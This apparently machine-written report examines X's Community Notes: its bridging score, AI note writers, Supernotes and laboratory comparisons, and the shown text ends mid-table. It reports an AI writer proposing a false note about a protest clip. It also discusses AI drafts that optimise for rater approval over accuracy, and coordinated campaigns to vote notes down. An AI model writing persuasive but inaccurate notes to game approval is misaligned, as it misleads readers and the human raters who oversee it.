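# AI-Written and AI-Ranked Community Notes: Evidence on Quality, Manipulation and Human Judgement

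## How crowd-written fact-checks work and how AI joined them

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme of X, the social platform formerly called Twitter. Volunteer contributors write notes, which are short corrections with links to sources, and other contributors rate them. A note appears publicly under a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, language models have proposed notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly. Its authors belong to the X team that runs Community Notes.

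The programme began on 25 January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. At first, notes appeared only on a separate website open to users in the United States, according to Rappler's *Twitter’s Birdwatch forum lets users add context to misleading posts*. In 2022 Twitter started putting notes directly under posts. Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* described the first people to see them there as a small, random group of Americans. Everyone in the United States could see them from 6 October 2022, and users elsewhere from that December. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own notes, and TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar features.

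### From request to display

Suppose a post presents an old photograph as today's news. A reader who doubts it can choose "Request Community Note". When enough requests arrive, X alerts its "top writers", contributors with a good record, and any of them may write a note, as *Request a Note* (2025) explains. In the feature's 2024 pilot, according to the Community Notes documentation, the threshold was five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever was higher, so a post with a million views needed forty. Contributors can also write notes without a request.

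Requests are a fairly weak way to get notes written. Of 98,685 requested posts that *Request a Note* examined, only 12% received a note from a top writer in response. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) found that requests cluster on highly visible posts while notes spread more widely across topics and languages, though top writers acted faster once X showed them the requests.

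The writer proposes a sentence or two and a link to a source, such as the newspaper that first printed the photograph. At first only contributors see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm turns their ratings into a status. A note with the status "Currently Rated Helpful" appears under the post for all users, while "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means that raters rejected it. Other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings", either because too few people have rated them or because raters with different viewpoints did not agree. Reaching Helpful status takes about ten ratings in practice, and Miller and colleagues count 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings as having fewer than that. A lack of ratings therefore explains roughly half of the undecided notes. The rest had enough ratings in principle but still did not reach Helpful status.

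Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible, according to the dashboard described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. A note can also lose its Helpful status. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day the note was back at Needs More Ratings.

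### Why the design looked credible

Two findings made crowd-written fact-checks seem worth trying. Groups of as few as fifteen lay people identified misinformation as accurately as professional fact-checkers in laboratory experiments reviewed in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) also cites surveys in which half of American adults, and 70% of Republicans, thought professional fact-checkers were biased.

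Twitter used bridging, which rewards agreement among people who usually disagree, because the larger political side could easily have dominated a plain majority vote. The algorithm infers viewpoints from how people have rated earlier notes, without using demographics, and credits a note for the support that shared viewpoint does not explain. The reasoning is that when people with opposite biases agree, they are probably responding to something other than bias, such as a good source.

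Raters say whether a note is helpful, and the system treats broad agreement on helpfulness as a sign of quality. Community Notes depends on this inference because nobody in the process certifies that a note is true. Outsiders can test the inference only because X publishes the ratings and the code.

### What notes achieve

The most-cited check of the notes' accuracy concerns vaccines. A team led from the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the programme's first year of worldwide operation. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reported that the team's reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*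 (2024). Vaccines are a favourable case because note writers have a large medical literature to cite. The figure also predates AI writers and should not be applied to their notes.

Broader evidence is more limited but consistent with this. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. A note was displayed on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Over a third of the notes in the second group added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so those notes were not mistakes. The greater concern is that most posts Grok judged inaccurate had no visible correction, although Grok's verdicts can also be wrong.

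In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans and varied what accompanied the misleading ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust was 0.59 for a bare warning from experts, 0.57 for a bare warning from the community and 0.63 for a full community note with an explanation. The explanation therefore increased trust, while attributing a bare warning to the community did not. Supporters of both Biden and Trump trusted notes more than expert warnings, though the gain was smaller among Trump supporters.

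Notes greatly reduce a post's spread once they appear, but much less over the post's whole life. Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts in 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted combination of posts whose proposed notes were never displayed, matched on earlier growth in engagement. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes. Over its whole life, it gained only 11.6% fewer reposts. Chuai and colleagues used a different method and a longer period and found the same pattern, with 61.2% fewer reposts after display and 14.9% fewer overall.

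Lateness explains the gap between those numbers. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a post collected half of its first 36 hours' reposts in 6.25 hours on average, while the median displayed note arrived after 18.1 hours. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Lateness may also explain why the literature looks inconsistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation, but a correction that works and comes late will barely change a platform-wide total. Notes also do not seem to reform the users they correct, judging by *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

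The human system's notes were mostly sound, but there were too few of them and they came too late. AI might fix both problems because it can write notes quickly and continuously.

### How AI writers came in

In July 2025, X announced its AI Note Writer interface, which lets outside developers connect programs that fetch posts and propose notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that, under X's terms, these programs "must earn the ability to write notes" and could lose it. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Raters see notes from the interface labelled as AI-generated.

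*World's First AI Community Note*, by Nathan Young, describes one of the earliest of these programs, which needs only a few steps. X passes along a post that has drawn enough requests. The program sends it to Perplexity Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web and returns a summary with citations. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, reads the post and the summary and either declines to write a note or drafts one of under 280 characters. Because language models are prone to inventing web addresses, the program then fetches the cited page and has Claude check that it supports the note. Further filters reject the draft if the post was sarcastic, the correction is trivial, or the note asserts that something did not happen. The program sends the remaining drafts to X, where human raters vote on them.

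The filter on negative claims came from experience. Young gave the example of rumours in late August 2025 that Donald Trump had died. A bad draft declared the rumours false, while the good version said that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters. A model that has read a handful of search results can report a sighting but cannot rule out every other possibility. Young called the writer "mediocre" at that stage, though its notes had appeared on screen over 700,000 times in three weeks.

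On 5 February 2026 X added a second route, the collaborative note. *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget, 2026) reports that Grok drafts a note when a top writer requests one. Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the model then decides whether a new version would be a real improvement. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) adds that scoring needs at least five ratings and that the status locks after two weeks without changes.

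### Drafting, selecting and rating

An AI model can do three jobs in crowd-written fact-checking, each with different risks. It can draft notes, which leaves the human check unchanged. It can select which drafts people see. It can also rate notes in place of people, which removes the human check or at least greatly reduces it.

Selection is the easiest to overlook. Young's filters do it on a small scale, and X's own AI writer does it on a large one, generating several candidates for a post, discarding those that other models predict will fail, and deleting published drafts whose early ratings look poor. Software was already involved in selection before AI writers existed. According to the Community Notes documentation, by 2024 X was choosing which proposed notes to show raters partly by how many likes and reposts it expected a post to receive. Raters still decide what the public sees, but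 only from among the drafts that reach them. X reserves rating for people, though a policy study by R Street (2026), an American think tank, discusses AI note raters among its recommendations.

### The proposal and its risks

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that both people and AI models should write notes, but only people should rate them. All notes would enter one pool, and the bridging algorithm would use only the human ratings. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, which put the core of the plan into practice the same summer.

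The paper predicts that AI writers would produce notes faster and in greater numbers, including corrections to obscure claims that no volunteer would get around to. It also predicts better notes, because human and AI drafts would compete for the same raters and the two kinds of writer have different strengths. Models are quick at pulling together published material, while people do better with breaking news, niche subjects and guessing how others will read a post. Ratings could also be used to train better models. The paper argues that the notes would remain legitimate because trust in them comes from who evaluates them, not who drafts them. The experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues does not fit that claim well, since participants trusted explanations and seemed to care little whether experts or the community stood behind a warning. Human rating may still be essential for keeping notes accurate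 and fair, but that is a separate argument from reader trust and needs its own evidence.

Li and colleagues identify several risks. They worry most about notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. If a note can be rated helpful without being accurate, a model tuned for helpfulness will tend to write such notes, and a stronger model can assemble credible-looking evidence for almost any claim. Human volunteers may lose interest once machines write most of the notes, and they might stop rating as well as writing. Notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style that passes the algorithm and crowds out anything more expressive. Raters may also have more notes than they can handle.

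An early case bears on the first of these worries. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that a new MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note never reached Helpful status, so X didn't display it, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), which reported the episode, also found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September still had no verdict. Human rating controls which notes X displays, but it can't stop contributors from taking screenshots of drafts, and it already had a backlog when AI wrote only a small share of the notes.

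To handle overload, Li and colleagues suggested a screening layer that would group near-identical drafts and send raters a small, varied set. They also proposed helping raters directly, for instance by having one model attack a note while another defends it. This second idea comes from scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too hard for them to check unaided. With screening, the more drafts there are, the more of the judging happens before any person sees them, a drawback that the slogan "only people rate" tends to obscure.

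## What the bridging score measures

Whether X shows a note depends mainly on one number, the bridging score. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explained how Twitter first computed it, and X's main scorer still uses the same model and penalties. The ratings form a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Almost every cell is empty, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026). The algorithm looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together come as close as possible to the ratings people gave.

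Recommender systems use this technique, called matrix factorisation, to guess what each person will like. Community Notes uses it to remove the effect of personal taste and keep what remains.

### The model and its gates

The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to press "helpful". *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a value of 0.17 on X's full dataset. The term i_u is the individual rater's leniency. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The bridging score, i_n, is the support for the note that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

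The axis has no preset meaning, but on X it lines up closely with politics. Its direction is mathematically arbitrary. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, read negative rater factors as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together by minimising a loss, summed over the observed ratings r:

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

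Minimising the squared errors keeps the predictions close to the actual ratings. The penalties shrink every number towards zero, so that a note with six lucky ratings does not get an extreme score. The penalty on intercepts (the i terms and μ) is five times the penalty on factors, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. If ten raters from one side like a note, a large f_n can fit their ratings with a smaller penalty than a large i_n. If raters from both sides like it, f_n cannot explain the pattern and i_n has to rise. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they cared more about not showing bad notes than about showing every good one.

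X shows a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass some smaller tests, including a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X refits the model every hour on roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

The algorithm fits the model once, drops raters whose judgements too often contradict the notes' provisional statuses, and then fits the model again without them. In the 2022 version, a rater had to match at least 66% of those statuses. The filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

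### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and holds everything about the raters fixed. Ten people rate a note "helpful", and each rating exceeds that rater's baseline (μ + i_u) by 0.8, which is close to the excess for an average rater when μ is 0.17. Each rater has a factor of either +0.8 or −0.8.

The penalty also needs converting. Laprevotte calculates that 0.15 acts on each note as 8.97, because the current version of the loss scales the penalty by the average number of ratings per note, which is about sixty. The factor penalty, at one fifth of that, acts as 1.79. Writing S for the sum of the ten rater factors, the loss is smallest where

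(10 + 8.97) × i_n + S × f_n = 8

S × i_n + (6.4 + 1.79) × f_n = 0.8 × S

With five raters from each side, S and the note's factor are both zero, and i_n = 8/18.97 ≈ 0.42, which is high enough for the note to be shown. With all ten from one side, S is 8, and the two equations give i_n ≈ 0.16 and f_n ≈ 0.63. That note fails both gates, even though the same number of people liked it just as much.

| Who rated the note "helpful" | i_n | f_n | Passes both main gates |
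|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each side | 0.42 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Seven from one side, three from the other | 0.395 | 0.16 | No, narrowly |
| Ten from one side | 0.16 | 0.63 | No |
| Ten with no measured leaning (factor 0) | 0.42 | 0.00 | Yes |

More one-sided support does not save the note, because i_n stays below 0.8/(1 + 5 × 0.8²), or about 0.19, however many raters with a factor of 0.8 join in. In this sense, the larger political camp cannot simply outvote the smaller one.

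In the last row, ten raters without a measured leaning produce the same score as real agreement between opponents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the penalty pulls a new rater's factor towards zero, so the model treats people it has little data on as neutral, and support from neutral raters raises i_n most reliably. A high score therefore means that viewpoint, as measured so far, does not explain the support. Both sides are usually involved, though. Only 2.2% of the notes X published in Laprevotte's data had fewer than three ratings from one side or the other.

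### Why the number of ratings matters

For a note with k ratings, write r̄ for the average amount left over in each rating after subtracting the rater's baseline and the effect of shared viewpoint. Then

i_n = r̄ × k/(k + 8.97)

The score behaves as if every note started with about nine extra ratings, each exactly at its rater's baseline. A note with fewer real ratings therefore needs a higher average leftover to reach 0.40: about 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.42 with 200. If every rating leaves 0.8, as in the example above, the note needs at least nine ratings. This fits the observation that notes take about ten ratings in practice to reach Helpful status.

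The bridging score mixes how much people liked a note with how many people saw it. Laprevotte rebuilt the main scorer and examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every requirement in the rebuilt version except the one on i_n. For 33.7% of them, the average leftover was already above 0.40, so more ratings of the same kind would have got them shown. But among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% got no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

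In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes on the same posts, largely because the AI notes arrived later. By the formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average leftover of 0.56 to be rated Helpful, while one with 51 needs 0.47. The difference in raw Helpful rates between human and AI writers therefore partly reflects when their notes arrived.

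AI drafts could also change how hard it is for a note to score well. The effective penalty scales with the average number of ratings per note, so many drafts with few ratings would lower that average and weaken the penalty, unless X adjusted it.

### How a "helpful" rating can hurt a note

The model subtracts from each rating the part it attributes to the rater's baseline and viewpoint. An extra rating moves the note's score, i_n, towards the remainder. If the remainder is smaller than the current score, the score falls, even when the rater pressed "helpful".

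A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. The note with five supporters from each side has a score of 0.42. If two neutral raters who call nearly everything helpful, each with a baseline of 0.9, also rate it helpful, each rating leaves only 0.1 to attribute to the note. The new score is (8 + 0.2)/(12 + 8.97), or 0.39, which is below the bar. A shared viewpoint can also make a "helpful" rating lower the score. If a note has a factor of 0.45 and a strong partisan with a factor of 1.0 rates it helpful, viewpoint accounts for 0.45 of the 0.8, leaving 0.35. With the note's factor held fixed, that rating also lowers a score of 0.42.

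Giving little weight to praise from someone who praises everything is reasonable, but counting that praise against the note is harder to defend. Under majority rule, an extra vote in favour never hurts a proposal, a property called monotonicity. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies a short list of such properties. Bridging has no comparable theorem. Laprevotte, citing *Finding common ground in a sea of alternatives* by Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), states that bridging-based ranking still lacks a formal account of what it guarantees, so researchers have to establish its properties by experiment. Laprevotte's proposed publication rule restores monotonicity.

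The bound of 0.19 in the worked example is a modest guarantee that depends on the rater factors being correct. In the real system, those factors change each time the model is refit, and raters can influence their own factors by how they rate other notes.

### The other parts of the system

X calls the model described so far Core. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's ranking guide, describes other versions that X runs on different subsets of the data. Core covers notes whose ratings come mostly from places where the programme is well established, such as the United States. Expansion covers newer regions, and topic models cover notes on particular subjects.

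X also uses a separate factorisation to score notes for harassment and abuse. A note gets Not Helpful status if raters on both sides clearly dislike it, with at least three raters from each side. Accuracy affects a note's status most directly through the "Incorrect" tag, which raters can apply to a note. When a surprising number of people who seldom use that tag apply it, the note faces a higher bar or X blocks it altogether.

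X also delays every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies. The delay can extend to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose its status. The model's inputs include whether ratings arrived in a burst and how raters judged other notes on the same post. In this 2025 version of the guide, the model could only delay a note, and matrix factorisation still determined its final status.

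X made a larger change on 10 November 2025, when it put a second learned model, the Gaussian scorer, into production. This model can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has first evaluated them, so a note no longer has to pass Core's gates to be shown. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, described a new scoring pilot that month as a response to complaints about slow notes. In Laprevotte's rebuilt version of Core, 59.2% of the notes X published after 10 November passed both main gates. Some of the rest failed because the rebuild is imperfect, so the share that other modules decided is uncertain. The volume effect probably matters less now than the formula alone suggests.

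### From agreement to quality

In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Asterisk magazine, Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team argues that people who have often disagreed tend to find the same note helpful only if it is very accurate.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the matrix factorisation algorithm with surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans rated the new algorithm's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. In a larger survey the following April, which included notes scoring somewhat below the publication bar, notes reduced agreement by 26%.

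These results support bridging as a way to find notes that persuade widely. But the surveys measured belief and perceived helpfulness, and a persuasive false note could have done well on both. A more recent check has the same limit. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings are less influenced by an interest in the post. In Laprevotte's analysis, 91% of the "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings these users gave to notes X had published were "helpful". This confirms that the approval is broad, but the review of 205 vaccine notes remains better evidence on whether the notes are true.

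Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that accurate notes receive it more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of proposed notes are accurate, and that 20% of accurate notes and 2% of inaccurate ones receive agreement. About 98% of the notes shown are then accurate. If more skilful writing raises those rates to 40% and 10%, twice as many accurate notes are shown, but agreement becomes weaker evidence of accuracy, and the accurate share of the notes shown falls to 94%.

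The gap between the two rates depends on whether raters judge independently, differ in ways that matter to the claim, and can check it. It also depends on whether writers optimise for the raters' approval. AI drafting mainly makes checking harder, and AI selection makes approval a target. AI rating could make judgements less independent and reduce the relevant differences between raters.

### Independence

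Condorcet's jury theorem, a classical result about group judgement, shows why independence matters. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 92% of the time. If all eleven copy the same source, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as one person.

Community Notes raters are only partly independent. Li and Bakker observe that someone may rate a note after learning the facts from another note on the same post. Some raters also act together. The Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty cases, besides the one about Jacqueline Kennedy, in which two Telegram channels urged subscribers to rate notes.

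Raters also have an incentive to predict what others will say. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes* explained that new contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero, raise it by reliably identifying helpful and unhelpful notes, and need a score of five before they can write notes. According to the programme's documentation, *Contributor Scores*, the programme compares their ratings with notes' eventual outcomes. In the 2022 system, Wojcik and colleagues guarded against plain copying by counting towards a rater's record only ratings made before a note had a status or other people's ratings were public, but raters could still guess the outcome.

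AI raters would weaken independence much more. Copies of one model share its training data and its mistakes, and even different models are trained on much of the same internet text. A thousand such ratings might contain little more information than a handful. The problem can also arise among human raters if they check notes with the same chatbot. If that chatbot runs on a model that also drafts notes, the model's errors could appear in both the note and the check.

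### Difference, and the single axis

Agreement between opponents is informative if they are biased in opposite directions on the claim in question. Core measures opposition along a single axis, so the score depends heavily on the choice to use only one.

There is decent evidence that a single dimension summarizes the data adequately. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second factor, the prediction error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress, and that extra dimensions may mostly fit noise when each person has given so few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used a 200-dimensional model and got note scores highly consistent with Core's.

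All of this concerns the average note, but a model that predicts most ratings well can still miss the division that matters on a particular post. For example, most of the people who rate a note about a border dispute might come from one of the two countries. If they include both left-wing and right-wing users, their shared national view would look like bridging. X's separate models for regions and topics partly address this, since each learns its factors from a narrower set of ratings.

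AI selection could make this weakness systematic. A model that predicts how left-leaning and right-leaning raters will respond will favour drafts that avoid offending either group, even if they offend or mislead along some other line. AI rating raises a further doubt. A language model told to judge as a conservative and then as a progressive may give different answers, but the difference comes from how the model represents those groups and may not reflect what real opponents would have noticed.

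### The ability to check

Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each rater does worse than chance. If each of eleven independent raters is right only 40% of the time, a majority is right about 25% of the time. Raters can easily do worse than chance on a plausible note about an unfamiliar subject.

Goyal and colleagues found evidence that raters differ in how well they judge notes. Using 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, they estimated how closely each rater's judgements follow note quality after adjusting for viewpoint. Each rater's estimates were similar across two halves of the data, which suggests a stable trait. Core gives all the raters it keeps equal influence on quality estimates, and Goyal and colleagues propose improving it by weighting raters by this trait.

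But "quality" here means the consensus that emerges from the ratings, because there is no outside list of correct answers. A specialist who spots an error that everyone else misses will look like a poor rater under both this method and X's own filter, because neither distinguishes expertise that the crowd lacks from noise.

AI drafting has its main effect here. A model can write about obscure claims and cite sources that few volunteers have the time or background to read. Raters can still judge whether the note sounds fair and whether the link goes to a respectable site. These signs are useful in human-written notes, partly because it takes a person some effort to assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. They are less useful when a language model can do this easily, which is the concern Li, De and colleagues raised.

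The same condition can also keep a correct note from appearing, because partisans will not accept it whatever the evidence. *The Trust Consensus Paradox*, by the extremism and disinformation research group ISD, found that only 10% of sampled high-engagement false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 had a visible note, after an average delay of 46 hours. ISD suggests that trust in the programme might decline if it addressed controversial content more often. Notes can also be missing for other reasons, such as a lack of ratings, so the 10% figure does not measure partisanship alone. Because raters' failure to agree on a note is weak evidence that it is wrong, the bridging score is better suited to choosing which notes to display than to deciding whether they are true.

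### Approval as a target

A measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Human writers have always tried to please raters to some extent, often by citing better sources and dropping the sarcasm. AI systems that select notes by predicted approval, such as X's own writer, optimise for approval far more intensively. This selects better notes to the extent that predicted approval tracks accuracy, but it also favours whatever else raters reward, such as a calm tone or a familiar newspaper's name. Both effects grow with the number of candidate notes.

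Researchers also judge AI notes by this score. De and colleagues measured the helpfulness of AI-drafted notes and their revisions by Core's i_n, computed from the full public dataset as of 5 May 2026, and Li and Bakker recomputed the same score for their comparison. The score is a natural choice because the data are public and it determines which notes are shown. But if a writer has learned to please raters without being more accurate, its notes will also score higher. Detecting this requires a check independent of the ratings, such as having specialists review a random sample of published AI notes.

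## Laboratory tests of AI drafts and simulated raters

In most laboratory studies, people preferred AI-written notes to human ones. It is harder to tell whether the AI notes were also more accurate, because most studies measured only approval, as the bridging score does. A few also had experts judge the notes or compared the notes with their sources.

### Supernotes and the simulated jury

Many posts have several proposed notes, but X shows none of them. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to merge such notes into one. In the paper's example, a post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One note pointed out that a president lacks that power and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another linked to a plan to keep medical debt off credit reports, and a third mostly argued with Biden. The Supernote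 combined the first two in neutral language.

To produce it, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, wrote 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. The prompt included the tags raters had attached to those notes and an instruction to write text that people with diverse opinions would agree on.

A neural network then predicted how individual raters would respond to each candidate. It took as input 512 numbers representing the post's text, 512 representing the note's text and two describing the rater (the leniency and rater factor that the bridging algorithm had already estimated). It output a probability for each of the three possible ratings. De and colleagues trained the network on the earliest 80% of 2.1 million past ratings and tested it on the latest 10%.

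For each candidate, the system picked raters at random to form a simulated jury, drew a rating for each juror from the predicted probabilities, and combined the ratings with the Community Notes algorithm. When the system instead took each juror's most likely rating, "helpful" came up too often and the average error in the final score rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Further checks removed candidates that were opinionated or too long, or that contained links not found in the original notes. The highest-scoring remaining candidate became the Supernote.

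On the test ratings, the network reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. De and colleagues also checked whether a simulated jury could pick the note that real raters had scored highest on a post. It succeeded on 76% of posts with two notes (guessing would succeed on half), 73% with three (guessing would succeed on a third) and 49% with more.

### What the Supernotes experiment found

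The test on people used 100 posts and 42 American adults, half of whom identified as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts, each with the Supernote and the best human note so far, and did not know which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the scale where "helpful" counts as 1, the Supernote's average rating was 0.76 and the human note's was 0.58.

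The human notes in this comparison had not reached Helpful status, so the result does not show that Supernotes beat the notes X displays. De and colleagues also used only posts where the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the human note. A working system would apply the same rule, but the 75.2% covers only posts that met it.

De and colleagues used a politically balanced sample but published no separate results for each side. The closest substitute is the bridging score. To compute it for the notes in the experiment, they had every participant rate ten divisive notes, which placed the participants on the main axis of disagreement. Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the human notes 0.24, which suggests that the preference for Supernotes was not limited to one side. Both averages were below the 0.40 a note needs for display.

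The simulated jury had scored all of these Supernotes above 0.40. One likely reason for the shortfall is that each note received only about five ratings, and the scoring formula pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. Another is that the system chose the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, which favours candidates the network overrates.

A second experiment measured how much the jury contributed. Twenty new participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. When both texts drew on the same human notes, they preferred it 59.1% of the time, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 50%. So the jury helped somewhat, but much of the advantage over human notes probably came from summarising several notes in clear prose, which all 100 candidates did.

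Nobody checked the Supernotes for accuracy. The model may use only facts and links that volunteers have supplied, which limits the risk that it will make things up, but it can still repeat a volunteer's mistake in more convincing language. The system also has to wait for human notes, and in the experiment it started an hour after the third one.

### Notes judged by experts

In *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*, Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had ten people with fact-checking experience judge corrections without knowing who or what had written them. The AI system, MUSE, combined GPT-4 with a web search that favoured publishers with a record of factual reporting. The posts being corrected dated from 2021 to 2023, and MUSE could use only pages published before each post, to rule out hindsight.

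The experts rated MUSE's responses 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for human notes with high bridging scores, 5.9 for GPT-4 without search and 5.2 for human notes with middling scores. They judged the text completely factual in 74% of MUSE's responses, 59% of the high-scoring human notes and 45% of GPT-4's responses.

These judgements also show that the bridging score tracked accuracy, but only loosely. The experts found the explanation fully accurate in 55% of the high-scoring human notes and 37% of the middling ones. The 55% is well below the 97% of vaccine notes that the review found entirely accurate, but the two samples differ. Zhou and colleagues covered many subjects besides medicine, and they counted a score of 0.35 as high, so some of their high-scoring notes would have fallen below X's threshold. Their experts also agreed only moderately on overall quality and less than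 that on factual accuracy, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Search made much of the difference. Without it, nearly half of the links GPT-4 gave led to missing pages. Zhou and colleagues later repeated this check with the much newer GPT-5.5. Without search, 43% of its references were still dead or irrelevant, compared with 2% for MUSE. The quality scores for GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, but models evidently still need search to write sourced notes.

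In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI note writer should search for. Their system lists what is missing, vague or disputed in a post and in any undecided notes on it, then searches for those points and writes a note from what it finds. One post claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material, and the five notes on it conflicted. The system flagged that the post didn't name the bill. Its search identified the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

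GitSearch produced notes for 99% of 488 political posts, whereas a method that summarises undecided notes could work on only 54%. Two evaluators judged 50 posts each and preferred GitSearch's notes to human notes with Helpful status in 69% of comparisons. The main advantage was fuller context. GitSearch scored 0.99 on factual accuracy and the human notes scored 0.94, which Singh and colleagues treat as comparable. GitSearch won 59% of comparisons against the same model with an ordinary web search, which is hard to distinguish from chance with about 100 posts.

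GitSearch also searched the web after the human writers had written their notes, so it could use information published later. An AI judge rated its notes for May 2025 more helpful than those for the following three months, which fits the idea that older stories are easier to check. The results may therefore overstate how well the system would handle breaking news.

### Do raters mistake fluency for accuracy?

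Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often confuse fluent style with factual accuracy. If so, human rating is a weak defence against persuasive but inaccurate AI notes. However, Wu and colleagues measured whether notes matched their sources.

The HealthNotes benchmark contains 1,268 human-written notes on health claims, half of which raters had found Helpful and half Not Helpful. Fifteen models wrote alternatives through a system called CrowdNotes+, using either the links the human writer had chosen or links the models found by searching the web.

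Each note then went through up to three checks, stopping at the first one it failed. GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited sources were relevant to the post, then whether the note distorted them. Finally, HealthJudge, a medical language model that Wu and colleagues had trained on past verdicts, predicted whether raters would call the note helpful. The table shows the share of notes that passed. "Accepted" and "rejected" refer to the raters' verdict on the original human note.

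| Writer | Passed both source checks: accepted / rejected | Passed all three checks: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 75% / 44% | 73% / 6% |
| o3, using the human's links | 88% / 68% | 87% / 41% |
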